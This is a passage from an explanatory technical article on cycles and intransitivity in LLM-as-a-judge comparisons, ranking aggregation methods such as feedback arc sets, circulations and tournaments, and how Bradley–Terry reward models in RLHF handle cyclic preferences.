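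Most non-transitive preferences occur on the inconsistent instructions. In the same group, 67 of the 588 inconsistent instructions are non-transitive, compared with one of the 217 consistent ones. Across all groups of three, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences are non-transitive more often on instructions with stronger order bias.

Xu and colleagues argue that order bias is not the only cause of contradictions, because some also occur on consistent instructions. They suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge's hidden criteria can produce cycles on their own, as with the buyer choosing among Christmas ornaments. This is plausible, but in the group of close models only one instruction supports it. The correlation also doesn't prove that order bias causes the other contradictions. When two answers are about equally good, the judge is more likely both to change its mind when they swap places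 and to produce a cycle, so the closeness of the answers could explain both.

Position switching reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17 to 44% compared with showing the answers once in a random order. The reduction was smallest for the three close models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, switching slightly increased non-transitive cases. In a single random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo usually gives a win rate near 0 or 1, depending on which answer comes first. Averaging the two orders brings these win rates to about one half, which counts as a tie, and PNT includes contradictions between ties and wins. The increase is therefore weak evidence that switching creates cycles.

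### Asking the judge for reasons

Xu and colleagues also tried six prompts on the group of close models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Some prompts used chain of thought, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before deciding. Some included a checklist of what a good answer to the instruction should contain, and some let the judge declare a tie.

| Prompt | Consistent instructions | Non-transitive instructions | Non-transitive, no tie band |
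|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Direct choice, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain of thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Chain of thought, tie option | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Chain of thought, checklist, tie option | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Chain of thought made the judge less sensitive to order but more than doubled the number of contradictions, even though order bias and contradictions otherwise rise together. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the judge's hidden criteria. If the judge writes new reasons for every pair, it may emphasise accuracy in one comparison and brevity in the next, so judgements that are each sensible can form a cycle.

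They also conclude that letting the judge declare ties makes it less transitive. The table only partly supports this. Without a checklist, the tie option reduced contradictions from 153 to 144, and the increase appears only in the last column. A declared tie presumably counts as one half, so it remains a tie even without the tie band. If so, the last column no longer shows only cycles when the judge can declare ties, and much of the increase may come from contradictory ties.

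Later studies conflict on whether reasoning makes a model judge more consistently. Yuanning Feng and colleagues, in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found that a small Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs contradicted itself on 45% of sets of four answers, compared with 20% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the reasoning model's ability to judge.

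Keeping the criteria fixed seems to be a safer remedy. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict 16% less often, and fitting its verdicts to a ranking took 11% fewer changes. The checklists in the AlpacaEval study were also the same for every pair, but they barely helped. Xu and colleagues think they were too coarse to separate similar answers.

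### Why the ranking depends on the baseline

Averaging the results over all 805 instructions gives a win rate for each pair of whole models. With position switching, none of the 1,140 possible groups of three among the 20 models forms a cycle. Xu and colleagues found one when they made only a single call per comparison, with the responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Across 50 repetitions of this single-call method, SNTD between whole models was about a third higher than with position switching, though that does not show how often such a cycle appears.

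GPT-4-Turbo's direct comparisons are consistent with a single ranking of the 20 models. But when Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the baseline and ranked all 20 by their win rates against it, the rankings differed. Only 20% of the models had the same rank under every baseline. On average, two baselines gave the same rank to 61% of the models.

The three-option example shows how this can happen with or without a cycle. The table's middle column uses the original win rates. The right-hand column uses the variant from the first section in which A beats C 60% of the time, so there is no cycle. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50%.

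| Baseline | Ranking in the original example | Ranking if A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%), A (50%), B (20%) | A (50%), C (40%), B (20%) |
| B | A (80%), B (50%), C (30%) | A (80%), B (50%), C (30%) |
| C | B (70%), C (50%), A (40%) | B (70%), A (60%), C (50%) |

In the original example, each baseline puts a different option first, which gives the same three rankings that quicksort produced with each option as the pivot. Removing the cycle still leaves three different rankings, and baseline C puts B ahead of A even though A beats B in 80% of comparisons. Leaving exact ties aside, every baseline gives the same ranking only if the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a much stronger condition than the absence of cycles. So the unstable ranks on AlpacaEval are a problem for the leaderboard, but they are not evidence of cycles.

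The same goes for the example Xu and colleagues use to illustrate intransitivity between whole models. GPT-4-Turbo has a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o has a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should then also beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, but the observed rate is 0.72, four percentage points higher. The three models do not form a cycle, because Claude 3 Opus loses to both of the others. The win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity if GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tie exactly, but not if GPT-4-Turbo's 0.50 was rounded down from 0.504.

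Some of the changes in rank may also be noise. With 805 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, and four of the 20 models have leaderboard win rates between 21.4% and 22.6%.

### Round-robin and SWIM tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament that compares every model with every other. They then fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model, counting the judge's probabilities as fractions of a win. To see whether this improves the ranking, they compared the result with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

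The round-robin ranking agreed with the human ranking better than AlpacaEval's did. Its Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, was 68.4%, compared with 63.2% for AlpacaEval. When both methods included a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, the figures were 86.3% and 82.1%. The Spearman correlations, another measure of agreement, were 96.4% and 95.0%. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so with the length correction the round-robin ranking disagreed with the human one on about 13 pairs and AlpacaEval's on about 17. The length correction alone reduced AlpacaEval's disagreements from 35 to 17. On this test, the judge's bias towards length, which can be transitive, caused more disagreement with the human ranking than the choice of baseline did.

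A full round-robin is expensive, because a new model has to meet every model already on the leaderboard. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper version called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which adds models one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen model that already has a score.
2. The program refits the Bradley–Terry scores.
3. The new model meets the opponent whose score is closest to its own, among those it has not yet met.
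4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the new model has played about log₂ M matches, where M is the number of models already ranked.

Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 matches instead of 190, and the resulting ranking agrees with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament's does. But like quicksort, SWIM can miss a cycle, because with three options it plays only two matches.

A full round-robin includes all three comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry fit still hides the cycle. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which in the three-option example is 60% for A and 45% for both B and C. The fit therefore puts A first, with B and C level, and implies that A beats C 60% of the time, although A actually loses to C 60% of the time. A leaderboard would show A about 70 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, with no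 sign of a cycle, so cycles have to be counted separately.

### Low averages and frequent cycles

How common cycles appear depends on whether one counts triples or articles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The models compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, separately on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On average, 0.8 to 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge and criterion, but 33 to 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

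Most of this gap arises because each article has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.45 cycles per article. If each triple independently had a 0.8% chance of being a cycle, about 36% of articles would contain at least one. The observed share was 33% for Llama-3.1-70B on coherence, the judge and criterion with this rate.

When cycles are more common, they are less evenly spread across articles. On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral-Small's triples were cycles. If triples were independent, about 90% of articles would have at least one cycle, but only 50% did. Cycles tend to cluster because a single upset can create several. If the last of eight summaries beats the first in an otherwise consistent ranking, each of the six in between completes a cycle. In the article with the most cycles for Mistral-Small, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. The maximum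 for eight summaries is 20, and coin flips would produce 14 on average.

Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of articles with a cycle as well as the average rate. This helps identify the articles on which a judge is unreliable, but the share depends heavily on the number of options. The full SummEval collection has 16 summaries per article, which form 560 triples. At the same 0.8% rate, about 99% of articles would contain a cycle if triples were independent. Order bias may also have caused some of the cycles, since the judges compared each pair three times, and three queries cannot be split evenly between two orders.

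### Newer judges

Both judges in the AlpacaEval study date from 2023, and newer judges are not always more transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for the newer Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Feng and colleagues tested thirteen judges, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-Chat, on 650 questions with six answers each. In the harder version of the test, all six answers came from the same model. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent judge, but swapping the order of the two answers still produced conflicting verdicts on 25% of pairs, compared with 44% for GPT-5-Chat. When the answers came from models of very different strengths, these rates fell to 7% and 14%.

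They also calculated how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking with ties. Gemini-2.5-Pro needed an average of 4.08 changes on the harder questions. Each pair that received conflicting verdicts in its two orders needs at least one change, and these pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08. For GPT-5-Chat, they account for 6.54 of 6.70. Nearly all of the two models' measured inconsistency therefore comes from order. Human judges needed 6.52 changes, of which conflicting pairs account for only 4.98. But different people judged the two orders of each pair, so some of the remaining contradictions may reflect disagreement between people.

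The kind of intransitivity a study finds depends largely on how it handles conflicting verdicts. Wang and colleagues first treated them as ties, as is common, and found that most violations came from these ties. They then added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders of the answers and chose the most likely outcome. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of four-answer sets with a contradiction fell from 11.7% to 2.8%, and exact agreement with the reference verdicts rose from 78.7% to 81.5%.

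Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, also counted conflicting verdicts as ties. They tested six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on school texts and student essays that people had already rated. No judge produced a strict cycle, but judging by the percentages, each test probably covered only a few hundred triples, so rare cycles could have been missed. Between 4 and 29% of triples had the same pattern as the coffee drinker's preferences: A tied with B and B with C, but A did not tie with C.

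As in the coffee example, this pattern may do little harm. Gemma-3-4B, the least consistent judge, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of pairs of school texts, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two judges' rankings agreed with the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Brocai and Becker argue that most inconsistency occurs between texts of similar quality, where a wrong verdict barely affects the overall ranking. Across their tests, a judge's consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart best predicted its accuracy. They accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard ranks models of nearly equal strength. GPT-4-Turbo also contradicted itself most often when comparing such models.

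## Deleting comparisons until a ranking remains

If a set of comparisons contains a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. One repair is to find the ranking that agrees with as many as possible and delete the comparisons that contradict it. This always produces a ranking, and fast methods can find a good one. But it treats the deleted comparisons as mistakes when they may not be.

### The ranking that agrees best

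Cohen, Schapire and Singer (2011; journal version 1999), in *Learning to Order Things*, split ranking into two stages. First, a program learns a preference function, PREF(u, v), which gives a number from 0 to 1 for any two items. A value near 1 means u should go above v, a value near 0 means it should go below, and ½ means no recommendation. Then the program looks for a ranking that fits PREF.

The test case was metasearch, which merges the result lists of several web searches. PREF is a weighted average of the lists' votes, and the program gradually shifts weight to the lists that best match users' feedback. Each list is transitive, but their weighted average may not be, as in Condorcet's paradox, so PREF can contain cycles even if no list contains a mistake.

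Cohen and colleagues measure how well a ranking fits by adding up PREF(u, v) over every pair in which the ranking puts u above v. If PREF is the win rate, the six possible rankings in the three-option example score as follows.

| Ranking | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.9 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.5 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
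| B, A, C | 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| C, B, A | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.1 |

Trying every ranking soon becomes impractical, since even 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Cohen and colleagues prove that deciding whether some ranking reaches a given score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the number of items grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains NP-complete even if each list only sorts the items into three levels. With two levels, such as relevant and irrelevant, a program can solve it easily by adding up the weights of the lists that put each item in the upper level, then sorting the items by these totals.

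For the hard cases, they propose a greedy algorithm:

1. For each item, add up PREF in its favour against every other item, and subtract the total PREF against it.
2. Put the item with the highest result at the top of the ranking and remove it.
3. Repeat with the remaining items.

In the three-option example, A starts with 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, while B and C each start with −0.2. The algorithm places A first, then B ahead of C because B beats C. This gives the best ranking, A, B, C.

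The algorithm always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement. The results in step 1 add up to zero, so the highest is never negative. Each item placed on top therefore has at least as much weight in its favour as against it, so the final ranking agrees with at least half of the total weight.

This is a weak guarantee. The scores of any ranking and its reverse add up to the total weight, so the better of the two also meets the guarantee. In the three-option example, half of the best score is 0.95, and even the worst ranking scores 1.1. The algorithm does much better in practice. Cohen and colleagues tested an improved version on 10,000 random preference functions for each size from three to nine items, and its rankings came within about 5% of the best possible agreement.

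### The minimum feedback arc set

Computer scientists often state the same problem in terms of what to delete. If we draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, a feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose deletion leaves no cycle. A minimum feedback arc set has the least total weight, where an arrow's weight can be the size of the winner's lead. The arrows that the best ranking contradicts form a minimum feedback arc set, so solving one problem solves the other. Reversing these arrows also removes the cycles, because every arrow then points down the ranking.

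The same ranking maximizes agreements and minimizes contradictions, but a guarantee for one problem may imply little about the other. Suppose 15 items have 105 comparisons, and the best ranking contradicts only 5 of them. A ranking with half the best agreement could agree with 50 comparisons and contradict 55. A method that contradicts at most three times the minimum would contradict at most 15.

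*Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (Ailon, Charikar and Newman, 2008) gives a simple method with this second kind of guarantee for tournaments, in which every pair has been compared and has a winner. The method is ordinary quicksort with randomly chosen pivots. On average, the resulting ranking contradicts at most three times as many comparisons as the best possible ranking.

The factor of three comes from cycles of three items. Suppose X beats the pivot and the pivot beats Z. The algorithm puts X above Z, which contradicts a comparison only if Z beats X, and then the three items form a cycle. Each item in the cycle is equally likely to be the pivot that splits the other two, so each of the three comparisons is equally likely to be the one contradicted. Even the best ranking must contradict at least one comparison in every cycle. The proof sums these contradictions over all cycles, without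 counting a comparison twice when cycles overlap.

However, a ranking that contradicts few comparisons is not necessarily close to the truth. *An efficient reduction of ranking to classification* (2007) considers a comparator that gets some pairs wrong relative to a true ranking. Randomised quicksort using this comparator gets, on average, at most twice as many pairs wrong as the comparator does. The ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons has the same guarantee, because it disagrees with the comparator on no more pairs than the true ranking does, and so adds at most as many errors as the comparator already made. Finding that ranking exactly is NP-hard, and it has no better guarantee for recovering the true ranking than running quicksort once.

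### Finding the cycles in five items

Before deleting any comparisons, a program can check with little computation whether there are cycles and where they are. Suppose that V beats four other items, W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z. These results fit the ranking V, W, X, Y, Z, but in the remaining comparison Z beats W.

The number of three-item cycles follows from the win totals, using the method from the section on neural comparators. With totals of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, one item beats the other two in 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of the ten triples. The remaining two triples are the cycles W ≻ X ≻ Z ≻ W and W ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ W.

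A program can locate cycles without listing them by finding strongly connected components, the largest groups in which a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm finds them in time proportional to the number of items plus the number of comparisons. In this example, V is a component by itself, and W, X, Y and Z form another because W ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ W.

No cycle passes through two components. Cohen and colleagues point out that any best ranking therefore agrees with every comparison between items in different components. Their improved algorithm orders the components, then ranks the items inside each one, trying every order if the component is small. In their metasearch data, components had fewer than five items on average. Splitting the items into components doesn't help with large random tournaments, which almost always form a single component.

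Most comparisons inside a component may be worth keeping. The component in the example contains six comparisons, but every cycle includes Z ≻ W, so deleting that one is enough. The fast methods don't always find it. After placing V, the greedy algorithm has a tie between W and X. Choosing W contradicts one comparison, while choosing X contradicts two. Randomised quicksort contradicts one comparison if its first pivot within the component is X or Y, and two if it is W or Z, for an average of 1.5.

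### Deleting or cancelling the cycle in the three-option example

In the three-option example, A beats B in 80 of every 100 comparisons, B beats C in 70, and C beats A in 60. C's majority over A is the smallest, so the method deletes that result, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. This ranking places A above C even though C beats A in most comparisons.

The choice depends entirely on the sizes of the leads. If we count only who wins each pair, the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each contradict one comparison, so they tie. With 100 comparisons per pair, sampling noise would make B's lead over C look smaller than C's lead over A about 7% of the time. The program would then delete B's win over C and rank C first.

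Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm*, treat a cycle of votes as a tie. With one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A, each option has one vote for it and one against, so there is no principled reason to prefer any of them. Their method cancels equal numbers of votes around cycles, and it cancels a vote for A over B against a vote for B over A.

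A circulation is a set of votes in which every option has as many votes for it as against it. The method cancels the largest circulation and ranks the options by the remaining votes. If several circulations are equally large, it chooses one that leaves votes in favour of as many preferences as possible. The minimum feedback arc set method instead removes as few votes as possible, but several sets can tie and lead to conflicting rankings. Atkinson and colleagues prove that the circulation method always gives a unique result, which a standard network-flow algorithm can find efficiently.

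If the method starts with the leads in the three-option example (60, 40 and 20), it cancels 20 votes from each. A keeps a lead of 40 over B, and B keeps a lead of 20 over C, so the ranking is again A, B, C. If it starts with all the votes, including those for the loser of each pair, it cancels 260 of the 300, leaving 20 for A over B and 20 for A over C. A still wins, but B and C are unranked, which matches the Bradley–Terry fit in the AlpacaEval section.

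If all three win rates were 60%, every option would have as many votes for it as against it, so the method would cancel all the votes and leave no preference. Removing a minimum feedback arc set would still leave a ranking, but any of the three options could come first.

Cancelling can also discard more comparisons than necessary. With one vote for each comparison in the five-item example, the largest circulation is the cycle W ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ W. The method deletes all four comparisons, though deleting Z ≻ W would have been enough. The remaining comparisons put V on top, W above Y and X above Z.

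### Filtering a judge's training data

Developers often train a small LLM judge to imitate the verdicts of a larger one, and the small judge may learn the larger one's contradictions too. To train more consistent judges, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, delete some of the larger judge's verdicts before training.

Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max as the teacher to compare 14 models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. It compared every pair in both orders, which gave 146,510 verdicts. For each instruction, their program finds the strongly connected components and ranks the answers in each component by number of wins, counting answers with equal wins as tied. It then drops every verdict that disagrees with this ranking, about 19% of the total, which is much less than deleting whole components would have removed.

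Their paper illustrates the filter with the five-item example above, using different letters. W and X have two wins each, and Y and Z have one each, so the filter counts each pair as tied and drops W over X and Y over Z. It also drops Z over W, which brings the deletions to three when one would be enough.

Yu and colleagues then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full or filtered verdicts and tested them on answers from seven other models. They measured intransitivity as the share of answers that lie in a component with a contradiction. It was 68.0% for the teacher, 64.3% for the students trained on the full data and 50.5% for those trained on the filtered data. Removing a random 20% of the data had almost no effect. When each student was tested on the instruction set it had trained on, the averages were 59.9% with the full data, 60.1% after random removal and 46.7%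 after filtering.

These percentages are much higher than the share of cyclic triples in the AlpacaEval study partly because they measure something else. ELSPR treats conflicting verdicts in the two presentation orders as a tie, and a chain of preferences can pass through a tie in either direction. If the judge ranks seven answers perfectly except for conflicting verdicts on the best and the worst, all seven count as non-transitive. Order bias may also explain much of the benefit of filtering, because the filter always drops at least one of two conflicting verdicts. A control that dropped only conflicting verdicts would show how much the search for longer cycles adds.

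The filtered students became more consistent, but their agreement with human ratings rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, a difference of about four instructions out of some 650. They were also more consistent than the teacher, though their agreement with human ratings was slightly below the teacher's 68.9%.

Yu and colleagues argue that contradictions come from low-quality data. The best evidence is a check that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added to the published version of *ELSPR*. Human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the data that the filter discarded and 52.6% of the data it kept. Agreement between the model and people was 51.2% on the discarded data and 80.6% on the rest. The filter therefore finds comparisons that are less reliable guides to what people prefer. But these figures do not show whether people disagree because two answers are almost equally good or because people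 value different things.

### Cleaning comparisons before reinforcement learning

Deletion can also change what a language model learns to write. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes several responses to a prompt, an LLM judge compares them, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. *Voting with the Graph*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), which removes cycles before calculating these rewards:

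1. The judge compares every pair of responses to the same prompt.
2. If a response has no losses, the program puts it at the front of a ranking, and if it has no wins, at the back. Otherwise it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and places it next from the front. It repeats this with the remaining responses.
3. The program deletes every comparison that contradicts the ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the comparisons that remain, adjusted for the average and spread within the group.

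This greedy method only approximates the minimum feedback arc set. Liu and colleagues use it because the exact problem is NP-hard, but their groups typically have at most eight responses. Eight responses can be ordered in only 40,320 ways, so a program could easily try them all.

The method matters only when the judge's comparisons contain a cycle. Otherwise it deletes nothing, and the rewards are the same as ordinary win rates on a different scale, ties aside. When judges compared four responses at a time, the share of groups with a cycle ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

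For a simple cycle of three, the result can be arbitrary. TCR records only which response wins each comparison, so in the three-option example each option has one win and one loss. Ordinary win rates would give all three the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. TCR has to put one of them first, and training then favours whichever one it happens to choose. The rewards before adjustment are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C if it chooses A, but 1 for C, 0 for A and −1 for B if it chooses C.

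Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts, five times with each method. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the model scored 52.9 with TCR and 51.6 with ordinary win rates, a difference of about two standard errors. It scored 52.5 with HodgeRank, which fits a score to each response by least squares without deleting any comparisons. When every comparison has a winner, HodgeRank's scores are rescaled win rates, so after adjustment it should give the same rewards as the ordinary method. The results for these two methods still differ by 0.9 points, which suggests that much of TCR's 1.3-point advantage could be noise too.

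The argument for deleting comparisons is that cycles mostly come from random errors. Liu and colleagues support this claim with a model in which the responses have a true ranking and each comparison is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. In this model, a comparison that reverses two responses far apart in the true ranking tends to belong to many cycles. In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and error rates of 10 to 30%, 85% of the deleted comparisons were wrong, compared with 20% of all comparisons. But the model assumes a true ranking, so its cycles can only come from errors. The simulations show that the method finds errors under that assumption, but they provide no evidence that real judges' cycles mostly come from errors.

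Most of the mistakes Qwen3-32B makes as a judge are probably consistent ones, such as always favouring longer responses, and removing cycles does not correct those. With one prompt, it disagreed with human labels on 14.3% of comparisons, and 6.7% of groups of four contained a cycle. If every comparison were independently wrong 14.3% of the time, about 34% of groups would contain a cycle. Ignoring ties, an independent error rate of about 2.3% would be enough to produce the observed 6.7%.

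Choosing a judge by its cycle rate could mean choosing a less accurate one. Another prompt reduced the share of groups with a cycle to 2.3%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in cycles to ties, because a cautious judge declares more of them, which leaves fewer comparisons to form a cycle.

### When a cycle is not an error

Both papers acknowledge that a cycle can come from real differences between criteria. Yu and colleagues give an example with three responses judged on rigour, vividness and richness, in which one response beats another if it wins on at least two of these criteria.

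| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | best | middle | worst |
| **B** | middle | worst | best |
| **C** | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. None of these judgements is mistaken. If a program deletes the judgement that C beats A, the data left for training a judge no longer record that C is more vivid and richer than A. Someone who wanted a vivid response would be better off knowing the criteria than the ranking A, B, C. Liu and colleagues accept that their method may remove valid preferences when the intransitivity is genuine.

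Disagreement among raters can produce the same pattern. Suppose a third of raters rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Any minimum deletion leaves one group's ranking and overrules the two thirds of raters who prefer that ranking's last option to its first. The circulation method would find no preference, which describes these raters better but doesn't help a program that must choose.

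Adding up the three win rates can show whether such disagreement is enough to explain a cycle. A ranking can agree with at most two of A over B, B over C and C over A. So if the same raters judge all three pairs, and each has a transitive ranking, the win rates add up to at most 200%. In the three-option example they add up to 210%, so at least 10% of the raters must have given cyclic answers. This limit doesn't apply if different people judged each pair.

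Repeating the comparisons can help distinguish the other causes. A cycle caused by random error will often disappear on a second try, while one caused by fixed criteria should return. A cycle that returns could still come from a fixed bias, such as order bias, so the judge should see each pair in both orders every time. A later section describes evidence that cycles in language models' own choices have a structure that random errors would not produce.

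If the cycles are real, it may be better to give up on a single ranking. Choromanski (2015), in *Learning how to rank from heavily perturbed statistics*, argues that minimising contradictions is the wrong aim when no good overall ranking exists. For example, people may compare cars with cars and films with films quite consistently, while comparisons between a car and a film mean little. His algorithm first divides the items into groups with few internal contradictions and then ranks each group separately. This keeps unreliable comparisons from distorting the reliable ones, but the algorithm answers at random when a user asks about two items from different groups.

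*Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* instead models noisy voting with preferences that can be cyclic. If the noise level is known, an algorithm can efficiently find the options most likely to be the best, although the corresponding problem is computationally hard when preferences must be rankings. So if someone only needs a winner, deleting comparisons until a ranking remains may be both unnecessary and harder than finding the winner directly.

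## Reward models fitted to pooled human comparisons

Giving each option a single score turns a cycle into a ranking, because scores can always be sorted. Unlike deleting comparisons, this removes no data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way to train language models on people's preferences, uses such scores. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices from one score per response. Training then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring responses. If the pooled comparisons contain a cycle, the scores still produce a winner, but the winner depends partly on which pairs people compared.

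### Fitting the scores

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Each training example contains a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the response they rejected. If r stands for the score, the loss on one example is

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Minimising this loss over the examples amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) spells out the assumption that people's preferences are complete and transitive. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

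Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down. The size of the push is the probability the model gave to the opposite result, so surprising results move the scores more. If the network is flexible enough to give every response its own score, the pushes cancel when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

This is why, as in the AlpacaEval section, the scores rank responses by average win rate when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that when both responses in a pair are drawn at random from the same pool, the scores rank responses by their Borda score, which is a response's expected win rate against a random member of the pool.

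### Three consistent raters and a cyclic majority

The previous section described raters who each have a transitive ranking but whose majority preferences form a cycle. Three raters are enough, with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with a win rate of 2/3.

When pooled comparisons of three responses form a cycle with a two-to-one majority in every pair, each response wins half of its comparisons. A reward model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so its scores reflect none of the majorities in the data.

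A similar population can produce the three-option example. Suppose 40% of raters rank the options A, B, C, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. The remaining 10% have cyclic preferences themselves and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Then A beats B in 40 + 30 + 10 = 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. As the previous section showed, a smaller share of cyclic raters could not produce these win rates.

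### What the fit does to the three-option example

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, say 100, A comes first and B and C tie, as shown in the AlpacaEval section. A's score exceeds the other two by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which leads to these predictions.

| Result | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 60% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% |
| C beats A | 60% | 40% |

All three predictions are 20 points too low. The errors must be equal because each response's predicted wins have to add up to its actual total. If the model predicts 20 too few wins for A against B, it must predict 20 too many for A against C, and the same applies to B and C. In effect, the fit lowers the win rate at each step of the cycle by the same amount until a set of scores can produce the resulting rates.

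A model that predicts 50% for every comparison has an average loss of 0.693 on these data, and one that stores the three win rates has a loss of 0.595. The Bradley–Terry fit has a loss of 0.680, so it achieves only about 14% of the possible improvement. It also makes the same predictions as a model that treats B and C as identical.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build a general argument on this kind of case. A reward model scores a response from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A coarse embedding loses information by treating different responses as the same. A finer one can distinguish more responses, but this reveals more cycles that no score can fit. In their experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. In those cases,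 the loss rose again with larger embeddings, presumably because the models were imperfectly fitted. Cycles alone cannot explain the rise, since a perfectly fitted model could ignore the extra detail and do no worse than before.

### The winner depends on which pairs people compared

If nobody had compared A with B, the scores would rank the responses B, C, A, because B beats C in 70% of their comparisons and C beats A in 60% of theirs. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) makes the same point about the cycle among consistent raters, where leaving out a different pair can put a different response first. The table gives the results for the three-option example.

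| Missing pair | Ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, then B and C tied | – | – |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 78% | 20% |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 86% | 30% |
| C and A | A, B, C | A beats C 90% | 40% |

The model ranks a different response first depending on which pair is omitted, and each time it confidently predicts the wrong result for that pair. The training loss doesn't reveal the error, because the two remaining win rates are always consistent with a single ranking and the model fits them exactly. Testing on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal it either if the test set omits the same pair.

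Comparing A with B less often, rather than never, can also change the winner. If people compare them half as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie for first place, and if they do so even less often, B wins. The best-fitting scores therefore depend on how often people compare each pair, so the winner can change even if every rater's opinions stay the same.

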